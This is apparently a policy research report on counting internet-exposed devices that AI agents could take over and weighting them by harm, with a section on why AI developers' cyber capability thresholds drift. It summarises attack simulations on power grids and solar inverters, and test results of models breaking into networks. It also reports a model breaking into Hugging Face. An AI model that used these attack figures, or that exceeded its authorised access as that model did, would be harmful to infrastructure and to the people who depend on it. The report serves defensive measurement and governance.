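A survey of AI servers shows how a series can avoid most of these problems. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the same probe from the same place to every IPv4 address, every day for a year, to find servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. The same method would work just as well for finding cameras of a particular brand.

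The daily count rose 53%, from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 a year later. In between, it climbed to 16,821 in April and fell to about 11,500 by July. Comparing only April and July would have shown a 32% fall, and comparing only April and the following February would have shown almost no change. The growth in Shodan's industrial count may also depend on which dates are compared. The count was 89,333 in July 2023 and 111,100 in April 2024, but Kopriva describes the whole period as fluctuation around a steady level.

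Xu and colleagues also recorded 152,137 different addresses over the year, over nine times the number online on the last day. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. So if each year's total covered a longer period than the last, it would rise even if the daily number didn't. On 11 days the count or the variety of models fell far below its recent median, because of network trouble or failures in data collection. The researchers flagged those days and left them out when calculating daily changes.

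### How fast agents improve

The third factor, the usable share, depends partly on the agent, and agents are improving much faster than the device counts are changing. The usual measure of agents' ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

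The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how models perform on security tasks, in which they must find and exploit weaknesses in a test system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers two estimates of the doubling time, made three months apart. The Decoder reports another estimate from the research firm Lyptus, which tested its tasks with ten security professionals.

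| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Equivalent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| Lyptus, for the period since 2024 | Security | 5.7 months | 4 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 8 months | 3 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested later, did substantially better than either of its trends predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because AISI's tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

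AISI has since moved to harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports one on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies to an agent profile without them.

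### Why task length does not give a takeover rate

The takeover rate can't always grow in proportion to time horizons. If time horizons grew tenfold in a year, a takeover rate that started at 15% would have to reach 150%.

The takeover rate depends on both the agent's time horizon and how hard the devices are to enter. For an agent with a time horizon of H hours, it is roughly the share of protected, reachable devices that a human expert could enter in H hours or less.

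Suppose 1% of the devices would take an expert less than an hour to take over, another 0.5% would take between one and eight hours, and the rest would take far longer. At METR's rate, an agent's time horizon would rise from one hour to eight, which is three doublings, in about 11 months, but its takeover rate would rise only from 1% to 1.5%. The next few doublings might add nothing. But if the agent could then find a new flaw in a popular camera model, the rate could jump by several percentage points, because all cameras of that model with the same software would have the flaw.

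Evidence suggests that many devices take very little skill to reach. Operation CameraSwarm took over most of its cameras by guessing passwords, which simple software can do. A longer time horizon makes no difference to how many such cameras an agent can reach, and only their owners or makers can change that number.

Test conditions also limit what the trends can show. Each of AISI's tasks has a solution, while many real devices may have no flaw that an agent could find in the time available. AISI itself calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. The Zero Energy result is closer to real conditions because nobody had planted a route for the models to find. But it covers only one network, so it can't be used to estimate what share of networks or devices agents can reach. Results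 there went from no successes to success in every completed run, which shows that a smooth trend can be a very poor predictor of results on a particular target.

### What pushes the number down

Since 29 April 2024, British law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to a network. Each device must have its own password or let the owner set one. Makers must also publish a way to report flaws and state how long they will provide security updates.

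The rule covers only new products, so it changes the whole stock gradually. If devices last five years and sales are steady, just over half of the consumer devices in British homes by December 2026 would have been sold under it. The best evidence that such a rule could work is indirect. Zukas found a low share of open devices for Hikvision and Dahua, which already had a similar requirement. Published scans can't measure the British law's effect on guessable passwords because responsible scanners don't try passwords. The law also doesn't stop an installer from giving every customer the same password, as one apparently did with cameras in the CameraSwarm campaign.

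The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is much broader, covering most hardware and software that connects to a network, including industrial equipment. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The main requirements start on 11 December 2027, when new products must have secure default settings and makers must provide security updates, usually for at least five years. It is too early to expect the law to reduce device counts. Industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to Umbelino, so if it is replaced at a steady rate, half of it would still predate the main requirements in 2037 or later.

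The number of exposed industrial hosts that Censys found in Europe fell from about 47,000 in 2024 to 43,000 in early 2026, or from 36.5% to 32% of its total. Umbelino's data for Belgium also show large falls in 2025, including 42% for Modbus, so at least part of the change is probably real. Censys suggests that NIS2, an EU directive on security in essential services, may have contributed, but notes that the data don't establish this. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the decline, but only Italy and Belgium put the directive into national law around the October 2024 deadline, so the timing doesn't fit France.

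Internet providers could lower the count much faster. Censys finds 70% of its industrial hosts on consumer and mobile networks, so blocking incoming connections to half of those would cut its worldwide total by 35%. But a provider that blocks only known scanners lowers the count without protecting anyone. The count can also rise suddenly, as it did in Egypt in January 2023, when Shadowserver saw a jump in exposed devices, apparently home routers, followed by attacks from infected devices in the same country. Shadowserver worked with the national computer emergency team to warn the networks and fix the problem.

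Warning owners works when researchers can find them, as it did for the American water systems that took their control screens off the internet. For equipment on a mobile network, the registration records often identify only the phone company, which does not control the equipment, so the owner may never hear about the exposure.

AI also helps defenders. AISI notes that they report significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. For devices, the benefit depends on whether a fix exists and reaches them. According to Umbelino, almost 30% of the flaws in the US government's industrial advisories have no patch or update. Xu and colleagues followed Ollama servers and found that, for each of five known flaws, under 3% of the affected servers installed the fix while they remained at the same address. Most of the improvement came from old servers disappearing and new ones arriving with newer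 software. Cameras may well be patched even less often, since few owners look at their software. If AI helps researchers publish more flaws than owners fix, the takeover rate could rise for a while.

### A protocol for an annual index

An annual index would start with a fixed list of queries for each class of device, run over the same weeks each year. It would report new products and protocols separately until they have two years of data. When a method changes, the old and new versions need to run side by side for one year. Cloudflare (2025) partly follows this approach in its yearly review of internet traffic, keeping its methods unchanged and adding new data sets alongside the old. Changes of method also complicate AI evaluation. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, it didn't re-test the oldest models, so it had to combine their old scores with new scores for later models to get a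 long-term trend.

The index should use at least two scanners and report IPv4 and IPv6 separately. Comparing two scanners' device lists from the same week would allow a capture–recapture estimate of how many devices both missed. Durumeric and colleagues recommend a random sample of addresses and ports to researchers who need representative data, because Censys's predictive scanning finds some services more easily than others.

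As a further check, the people running the index could put the same set of test devices online each year and record what share each scanner finds. If a scanner found 60% of them one year and 75% the next, a 25% rise in its raw count could come entirely from better scanning. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) describes a related use of decoys, which researchers put online to observe how four search engines scan.

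Decoys should be removed by the same written rules for every year in the series. Publishing the totals before and after removal, as happened by accident with Censys's totals of 138,000 and 134,000, lets readers see how much the count depends on those rules.

Scans can't show what is behind routers or what access owners have given agents, so the index also needs a panel of homes that agree to an inspection every year. Following the same homes also takes fewer homes than drawing a new sample each year. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of homes that have given an agent access to a device, two separate samples would need about 1,100 homes each. A panel might need only about 220 if most homes' status stays the same from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.8).

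Inspectors would have to tell a family about an open camera, and the family would presumably fix it, so the homes in the panel would gradually become safer than other homes. Replacing a fifth of the homes each year and comparing the new ones with the old would show how large this bias is. Offices and factories need their own panels, which will be harder to recruit.

Researchers should test each year's devices with two agents. One should have the same model, tools, time and budget every year. A model with downloadable weights suits this role because no company can change or withdraw it. The other should be the strongest agent available at the time. Both should get the latest published advisories, since an attacker with an old model can read them too.

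| | Fixed agent | Current agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover rate, first year | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Takeover rate, second year | 0.8% | 1.4% |

In this invented result, the same agent fills both roles in the first year. Better-protected devices then cut the takeover rate by 20%, and the newer agent raises it by 75%, for an overall rise of 40%. Testing only the current agent would not show that the devices had improved. A second current agent, built on the best downloadable model, would represent attackers who can't use the leading companies' models or want to avoid their safeguards. AISI estimates that such models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on security tasks, down from 6 to 10 months.

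Every figure needs an error range, and the range for growth is wider than the range for any one factor. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the change in stock is uncertain by 5%, the change in the reachable share by 10% and the change in the usable share by 20%. If these errors are independent, they combine to

√(5² + 10² + 20²) ≈ 23%

The number of usable devices then grew by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from the usable share. Measuring the stock perfectly would only reduce the combined error from 23% to 22%, while halving the error in the usable share would reduce it to 15%.

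## Weighting devices by what they can see or do

An annual index that only counted the cameras an agent can use would give a camera overlooking a border the same weight as one overlooking a bird feeder. If owners secured 1,000 bird-feeder cameras in a year when ten more border cameras became usable, the count would fall by 990, although the situation had probably got worse. To correct for this, the index would have to weight each device by the harm somebody could do with it.

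### Damage and effort

The computer scientists Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing devised a metric for a similar problem in software. Two programs may have the same number of entry points, but one program's may be far more dangerous than the other's. Manadhata and Wing define a system's attack surface as the methods (pieces of code), channels and data that an attacker can use to cause damage. They weight each one by its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A method that runs with full administrator rights therefore counts for more than one with ordinary rights.

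The same ratio works for devices. In this invented example, each group's contribution is its number of devices times the damage score, divided by the hours of effort per device.

| Group | Number | Damage score | Hours per device | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras facing gardens | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Electric heaters | 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cameras facing a border road | 10 | 100 | 2 | 500 |
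| Water-pump controllers | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 1,212 | | | 2,520 |

The border cameras make up under 1% of the devices but 20% of the weighted total. If their damage score were 1,000 instead of 100, they would make up 71% of the weighted total.

Dividing by effort gives the pumps almost no weight, because each takes 100 hours. This is useful for predicting which devices an attacker in a hurry would try first. But a count of usable devices already accounts for effort, since the agent profile sets the time available, so dividing by effort would count it twice. It is better to weight each usable device by its damage score alone. If the profile allows ten hours per device, the pumps aren't usable and the other three groups total 3,000. If it allows 100 hours, the pumps add 2,000, which is 40% of the total.

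Manadhata and Wing report separate totals for methods, channels and data. Sensors and actuators also need separate totals, because seeing a street and running a motor have no obvious common unit.

### Cameras in war

While American and Israeli forces were bombing Iran early in 2026, a poultry farmer in northern Israel opened the app for the webcam outside his chicken coop and saw that its language had changed to Arabic. Israel's National Cyber Directorate found that hackers had taken control of the camera, Michaels and colleagues report. The camera also had a view of Israeli forces moving along the Lebanese border. The directorate helped the farmer secure it and turn it so that it no longer showed the forces.

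Turning the camera reduced its military value to almost nothing, even if the hackers got back in. No scan or sales figure would have shown that change. The camera's original view is also the main published evidence of the hackers' purpose, since the account doesn't identify them or describe what they did with the pictures.

Censys summarises three other reports of cameras in war:

- In March 2026 the security company Check Point reported that Iranian operators had targeted cameras across Israel and neighbouring states after the conflict began.
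- The *Financial Times* reported that actors attributed to Israel had long-term access to Tehran's traffic cameras.
- In 2025 the United States and allied agencies said that a Russian military intelligence unit had probably used private cameras near border crossings and railway stations since 2022 to monitor aid shipments into Ukraine.

Together these are good evidence that armies want access to civilian cameras, but much weaker evidence of how much the cameras helped, because Censys doesn't report outcomes. Censys also warns against reading military intent into every attack on a camera, since many kinds of attackers scan and exploit them. Some useful views are available without an attack. For example, World Monitor, a popular app for following conflicts, includes live feeds from public webcams.

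A weight for cameras therefore has to reflect location, direction and date. Scanning companies can only roughly estimate a camera's location from its internet address, which doesn't show which way the camera points. A road camera may matter a great deal while convoys are passing but very little a month later. The weight also depends on who is watching, because a view of a railway yard that helps an army is useless to most burglars.

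### Video that nobody has to watch

Access to many cameras used to have limited value because somebody had to watch the video. A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of it a day. If one person can follow four screens for an eight-hour shift, watching it all takes 750 people.

A model that interprets images can do much of this work from stills. Suppose it examines one still from each camera every ten seconds, each still uses 300 tokens, and a million tokens cost 10 US cents. Each camera would then produce 8,640 stills a day, which would cost about 26 cents to examine, or $260 for all thousand cameras. At $100 per shift, the 750 people would cost $75,000. These prices are assumptions, but even if the model cost ten times as much, the people would cost nearly 30 times more than the model. Skipping stills in which nothing has moved would reduce the model's cost further.

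Some people would still be needed to check the model's false alarms. If the model wrongly flags one still image in 10,000, a thousand cameras produce 864 false alarms a day, which one person could check in under five hours at 20 seconds each. A million cameras would require about 600 people. Someone with access to that many cameras would need a more accurate model or a narrower search.

When footage takes little human effort to analyze, the weight of cameras that rarely show anything of interest probably rises most. An army would have found people to watch a border crossing anyway, but nobody would have watched 10,000 driveways in case a particular car went past. Cameras can also be worth more together than the sum of their individual weights, because 50 street cameras along a route show where a car went, while one shows only that it passed.

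### Appliances and the power grid

A single well-placed camera can do serious harm, which is rarely true of a single electric heater. The concern with most household actuators is that an attacker could use very many of them at once. Researchers have studied this risk most closely for power grids.

The electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. If many appliances switch on together, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz (cycles per second). Other generators then produce more power. But if the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

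*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who controls many air conditioners and water heaters. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1% rise in demand overloaded some power lines, and their failure overloaded others, until 263 lines had failed and 86% of demand went unmet. The attack would take about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households. The Mirai botnet had about 600,000 devices, but most were cameras, recorders and routers, which use little power.

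Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argued that these simulations left out much of the equipment that protects real grids. One protection, load shedding, automatically cuts off some customers when the frequency drops, to keep the rest of the grid running. They modelled a real North American regional grid with over 5,000 nodes. A 1% rise in demand lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 hertz, and the grid settled without any protection acting. After a 10% rise, load shedding cut off 5% of demand and the grid stabilised. Even a 30% rise, which would take about 24 million air conditioners, did not cause a complete blackout, although parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies.

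Huang and colleagues also doubted the Polish result. Grid operators must be able to withstand the sudden loss of any single component. Texas, for example, keeps 2,700 megawatts (MW) in reserve, nearly 4% of its peak demand, in case two nuclear units fail together. They suggest that if a 1% rise in demand could bring down the Polish model, the model didn't meet this standard.

Load shedding spares hospitals and prevents a collapse that could take days to reverse, but many people would still lose power. In the model, 5% of demand is about 4,100 MW, roughly what three million American homes use on average.

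Huang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker's appliances were spread evenly across the grid. Shekari, Cardenas (who worked on both studies) and Beyah dropped that assumption in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022). In a standard test model of the New England grid, they confirmed that evenly spread attacks mostly fail. But an attacker who chose a moment when the grid was weak and used appliances in three vulnerable areas could often black out the whole model. Because the vulnerable areas change during the day, the attacker needed to control 150,000 devices of 3 kilowatts (kW) each, but only about 11,550 of them would switch on in a given attack, adding less than 0.6% to demand.

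That attack depends on good information. Out of 9,139 possible combinations of three areas, only five or six worked well at a given time. When the attacker's data on power use were wrong by an average of 5%, the attack's performance fell by about 26%. The model is also small, with less than a tenth of Texas's peak demand. Shekari and colleagues propose cutting demand first where the voltage is falling fastest, instead of evenly everywhere. In their simulations, this made the attacks much less successful.

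*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) uses a model published by the grid operator to find how large a sudden rise in demand would trigger load shedding in Great Britain. The threshold was 1,027 MW, about 2.6% of demand, and it rose to 1,541 MW with 500 MW of fast-acting batteries.

| Study | Modelled grid | Sudden rise | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
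| Soltan and colleagues | Poland | 1% | 210,000 air conditioners | 86% of demand unmet |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 1% | 822,000 air conditioners | Nobody loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 10% | Over 8 million air conditioners | 5% of demand cut off |
| Shekari and colleagues | New England test model | Under 0.6%, in three areas | 11,550 of the attacker's 150,000 | Blackout at certain times |
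| Maksud and Lakshminarayana | Great Britain | 2.6% | About 340,000 at 3 kW each | 5% of demand cut off |

The later studies suggest that appliances switching on at random are unlikely to cause a collapse, but outages seem plausible if an attacker controls enough of them. A well-informed attacker might cause a collapse with far fewer devices. All of these results come from simulations that assume the attacker already controls the devices.

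The British figures also show why a fixed weight per heater doesn't work. In that model, 300,000 heaters of 3 kW each would push the frequency just outside its legal limit, but nobody would lose power. About 340,000 would trigger load shedding, which would cut off 5% of the country's demand. A weighted sum would rise by only 14% between these two cases. An index should instead report how many megawatts an agent could switch in each grid, next to the amount that the grid can withstand.

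One company may control all of those megawatts. About 147,000 car chargers drawing 7 kW each would reach the British threshold, so a flaw in a large charging firm's servers could be enough to reach it if that many cars were plugged in and ready to charge. Britain plans security rules for organisations that control large loads, and Maksud and Lakshminarayana note that such thresholds could be used to help decide which organisations the rules should cover.

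### Solar inverters

A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. Many are online so that owners and installers can monitor them. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) counted 66,379 exposed solar hosts in over 150 countries, including monitors and gateways as well as inverters. At least 11,826 appeared to have known flaws, based mostly on their software versions. The software version alone doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit those flaws.

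The researchers then estimated what an attacker could do with the exposed systems on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. They found 571 vulnerable systems there, inspected them individually and checked satellite images for solar panels. The systems they judged open to attack could produce 41.1 MW, or 3.7% of the island's peak demand. In a model of Oahu's grid, an attacker who controlled all of them could push the voltage more than 20% below normal at 18 of 37 points; the limit is 10%. Low voltage can overheat motors and lead to outages. The attacker could also overload six of 89 lines, by up to 12%.

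These numbers are worst cases. The researchers solved a separate problem for each point and line, so an attacker could choose any of the 18 points, but they wouldn't necessarily all fail together. The calculation also assumes that the attacker controls every system at once.

Raymaker and colleagues stress that attacks through inverters need far fewer devices than attacks through appliances. The Polish attack needs 210,000 air conditioners, about 370 times as many devices as the 571 systems on Oahu. But if all 571 systems contribute to the 41.1 MW, they average 72 kW each, while an air conditioner uses about 1 kW. The rest of the difference arises because Oahu's grid is small, so the attack there needs only a fifth as much power. Inverters also give more direct control over voltage. Raymaker and colleagues say that attacks through appliances can't manipulate voltage as inverters can, but the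 blackouts that Shekari and colleagues simulated were voltage collapses caused by appliances alone.

Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, answer "yes-and-no" to whether attacks on inverters threaten Australia's grid. Grid operators set their reserves to cover accidents such as a power station failure. An attacker could wait for a sunny hour when solar output is high and reserves are low, and might then need to control only a fairly small share of the country's rooftop solar to destabilize the grid. The researchers expect an attack without such planning to have little effect. They also describe a flaw in Solarman, a platform for managing inverters, that could have let attackers generate login tokens for any account.

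In December 2025, a similar, coordinated attack disrupted renewable-energy systems across Poland through exposed control interfaces, according to Raymaker and colleagues. A later analysis estimated that a broader attack could have removed over 1,000 MW of generation at once.

### Robots

A single robot can injure someone. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of a robot lawnmower, a robot window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that a person wears). An AI tool from Alias Robotics, given only each product's name and access to the robot, found 38 flaws, 16 of them critical.

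The tool reached the maker's server from one mower and found that it could command 267 mowers, much as one login had given access to thousands of DJI vacuums. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands over Bluetooth from up to 70 metres away without a login. An attacker could also switch off the window cleaner's suction while the device was working.

The researchers chose these three products, so the results don't give a rate for robots in general. Both companies also sell robot security services. People guided the tool and intervened when tests reached the makers' cloud servers, so the tests show that an agent can do much of the work under expert supervision. They don't establish IOActive's broader claim that the need for specialised knowledge no longer protects robots.

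The three robots would also need quite different weights. An agent anywhere could command the mowers through the server, while an attack on the exoskeleton over Bluetooth needs a phone or another device nearby. The window-cleaning robot could kill somebody if it fell from the tenth floor, but may only break if it falls from a ground-floor window.

The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which IOActive helped develop in 2018, adds three factors that the usual severity scores for software flaws leave out: the effect on safety, the robot's surroundings and any further effects on physical systems. It is a useful precedent for weighting devices by consequence, but an index has to score whole groups of devices rather than individual flaws.

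Robots also make it harder to separate sensors from actuators. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes flaws in walking robots from the Chinese maker Unitree that could give an attacker within radio range full control and let the attack spread to nearby robots. Such a robot has cameras, microphones and motors, and it can carry its camera into another room. Its camera should therefore have a higher weight than the same camera fixed to a wall.

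### What to report beside the plain count

For each class, the index could report the plain count and one measure of consequence in units that people can check.

| Class | Measure of consequence | What researchers can measure | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and microphones | Number in homes, on streets and near sensitive sites | Locations and views, in a sample whose owners agree | Which sites are sensitive, and how much worse one view is than another |
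| High-power appliances and inverters | Megawatts an agent could switch in each grid | Power ratings, with grid limits from simulations | How well informed the attacker is |
| Robots and vehicles | Number that could seriously injure someone | Speed, weight and force | How often people are in the way |
| Industrial controllers | Number of people who depend on the equipment | Operators' customer records | Whether staff could take over by hand, and for how long |

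Choosing how to combine these into one number takes the most judgement. No experiment can establish how many views into bedrooms are as bad as one broken leg or an hour without electricity. Anyone who publishes a single total should calculate it with several sets of weights and show whether they lead to the same conclusion. In the invented example, with 100 hours allowed per device, the pumps make up 40% of the total if their damage score is 1,000 but only 6% if it is 100.

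Weights, like scanning methods, need to stay the same across the years being compared. If a war begins and the score for border cameras rises tenfold, the weighted total could jump even though no device has changed. Reporting the new year's total under both the old and new weights would separate changes in the devices from changes in the world around them.

Rare devices with very high weights make sampling difficult. Suppose one camera in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000 and all the others have a weight of 1, so the true average is about 2. A random sample of 1,000 cameras has about a 90% chance of including none of the high-weight cameras, which would give an average of 1. If it included one, the average would be about 11. Researchers could avoid this by first listing border crossings, railway stations and pumping plants, then checking the cameras and controllers at those sites with the operators'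 permission.

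## What growing reach means for capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a government's rule requires stronger safeguards. Leading AI developers decide which safeguards a model needs mainly by testing what the model can do. But the harm an agent could do also depends on how many cameras, heaters or pumps it can reach. If that number grows, a threshold that was low enough when it was set may be too high a few years later.

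### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual steps, naming a severe harm and then the abilities that could lead to it. A harm is severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The abilities fall in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can measure the ability and the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools of about 2021.

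For cyberattack, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

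Next, OpenAI tests the model, starting with automated tests on a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since better tools may later bring out more. An internal group of leaders reviews the results and can ask experts for a closer study before judging whether the model has crossed a threshold.

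The last step is to add safeguards. A model at the High level needs them before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development.

OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after another of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and used the time to isolate its training systems and control their network connections. It released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

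*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, explains why most policies use capability thresholds. Training compute is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to risk. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct, but it requires estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two.

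### What the current policies cover

The other main policies take similar steps but cover different abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, has a threshold for cyberattack. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, none for cyberattack.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety rules for developers of the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to always assess four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet this code and a Californian law, has three tiers for each of those two risks.

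| Policy | Cyberattack | Autonomy and replication | What can prompt a new look at a model already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High and Critical thresholds, both mainly about hardened targets | Topics for research, with no threshold | A significant change in how OpenAI deploys the model, or signs that safeguards are failing |
| Google | Enough help with attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A level for stealth and awareness of its situation, but none for replication | Monitoring after release, including incidents |
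| Anthropic | None | A threshold for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", but none for replication | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Three tiers, the top two close to High and Critical | Three tiers for loss of control, mostly exploratory | Reason to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |

Anthropic removed the replication threshold from its policy in October 2024, before the 2026 rewrite. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. It had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not call for those safeguards. The current text mentions replication only in its list of past changes, so the checkpoint is gone too. The policy still has no replication threshold after the study in which two Anthropic researchers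 warned that small models might copy themselves across household devices.

OpenAI lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research topic that it may later track formally. Its framework for the EU gives a similar example in the top tier for loss of control, a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 list of cyber thresholds still had an entry for Anthropic, covering the ability to automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent. The company may still have cyber safeguards, since it handles some legal duties and everyday misuse in other documents.

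None of the three companies mentions the number of devices a model could reach in its policy, though some consider changes in the outside world. Google chooses its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, "informed by the threat landscape at that time". It also recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that could greatly help cyberattackers, partly because it expects automated defences and society to adapt. If expected improvements in defence can justify lighter safeguards, expected growth in the number of targets should count in favour of stronger ones.

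Google's cyber threshold is also worded in terms of expected harm, which rises if the same attack can hit more devices. But when Google releases a new version of a model, it decides whether to repeat the full assessment based on how much the model's abilities have grown, so an increase in the number of devices would not by itself prompt new tests.

OpenAI's framework for the EU has a similar gap. OpenAI checks every six months whether it needs to update its report on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. By that test, no update is needed when the model stays the same but its reach grows. A separate clause requires an update if OpenAI has good reason to believe that the basis for accepting a risk has been "materially undermined". This clause could cover growing reach, but OpenAI's examples are further training,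 new uses or integrations, and serious incidents.

Anthropic comes closest to including reach. One of its "capability or usage" thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable, if people gave it more access. But Anthropic has AI companies and governments in mind, rather than homes and power grids.

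### How a fixed threshold drifts

In this invented example, a country's power grid can absorb a sudden rise in demand of up to 1,000 megawatts (MW), close to the simulated British limit in the previous section. A developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if someone could use it to switch on devices that together draw more than that. The country's connected heaters and car chargers average 3 kilowatts each, and all are ready to draw power.

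| | First date | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Devices the model can reach | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Their combined power | 6,000 MW | 12,000 MW |
| Share of them the model can use | 10% | 9% |
| Power the model can switch on | 600 MW | 1,080 MW |
| Share at which it would reach 1,000 MW | 16.7% | 8.3% |

On the first date, the developer calculates that a model would have to use 16.7% of the devices to reach the limit, and sets its capability threshold there. The model scores 10%, so it needs no extra safeguards. Two years later the same model scores only 9%, because owners have secured some of the devices. But it can now switch on 1,080 MW, which is over the limit, so the threshold should have fallen to 8.3%.

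In general, the right threshold is the harm limit divided by the product of the number of reachable devices and the harm each can do. A threshold can also become too strict if the number of reachable devices falls. If internet providers had blocked access to half of the original devices, a model would need to use a third of the rest to reach the harm limit, and the old threshold of 16.7% would restrict some models unnecessarily.

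The available data suggest that drift from exposure alone is slow. Counts of exposed industrial equipment have recently risen or fallen by only a few per cent. Even if the number of reachable devices grew as fast as IoT Analytics' count of all connected devices, about 14% a year, it would take over five years to double. METR's measure of what agents can do doubles in under four months. If a developer releases a new model every few months, its models will therefore usually cross a threshold because they have improved, long before drift makes much difference.

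Access that owners grant can grow much faster. When Google opened its smart-home system to other companies' agents in September 2026, Claude became able to operate devices it could not reach before, although the model had not changed and Anthropic had not made the decision. It is unclear whether a new connection from another company would count as a change in "deployment conditions" under a policy like OpenAI's, whose examples are all things OpenAI itself might do, such as releasing a model's weights.

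Drift also affects models that have already crossed the highest threshold, because developers have to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If harm is proportional to both reach and the share of requests that succeed, Astra would have to refuse 95.75% to keep the risk the same after reach doubled. But the share of successful requests fell by a factor of nearly five from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, which would offset more than two doublings. The true effect could be quite different, since the test requests aren't a sample of real ones and OpenAI has other safeguards in addition to refusals.

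### Whether cyber tests already reflect the environment

A critic could reply that developers update their tests as threats change. For Astra, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to keep updating their threat models, which describe who might attack, how, and with what result. A developer that followed this advice would add tests for smart-home devices if attackers turned to them.

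Up-to-date tests address part of the argument. They show how hard current software is to break into, so they capture changes in the takeover rate, at least for the products tested. But they don't measure the number of targets. A model that can break into a particular browser gets the same score whether a thousand or a billion people use that browser.

The tests also concentrate on difficult targets, while many exposed devices are easy to break into. The CameraSwarm operator apparently used no AI and mostly guessed passwords. No reasonable threshold for AI would have prevented this, because guessing passwords doesn't take a capable model. If the number of cameras with guessable passwords doubled, the risk from ordinary software would double too. Under OpenAI's "net new" test, a harm that people can already cause with old tools isn't a reason to restrict a model.

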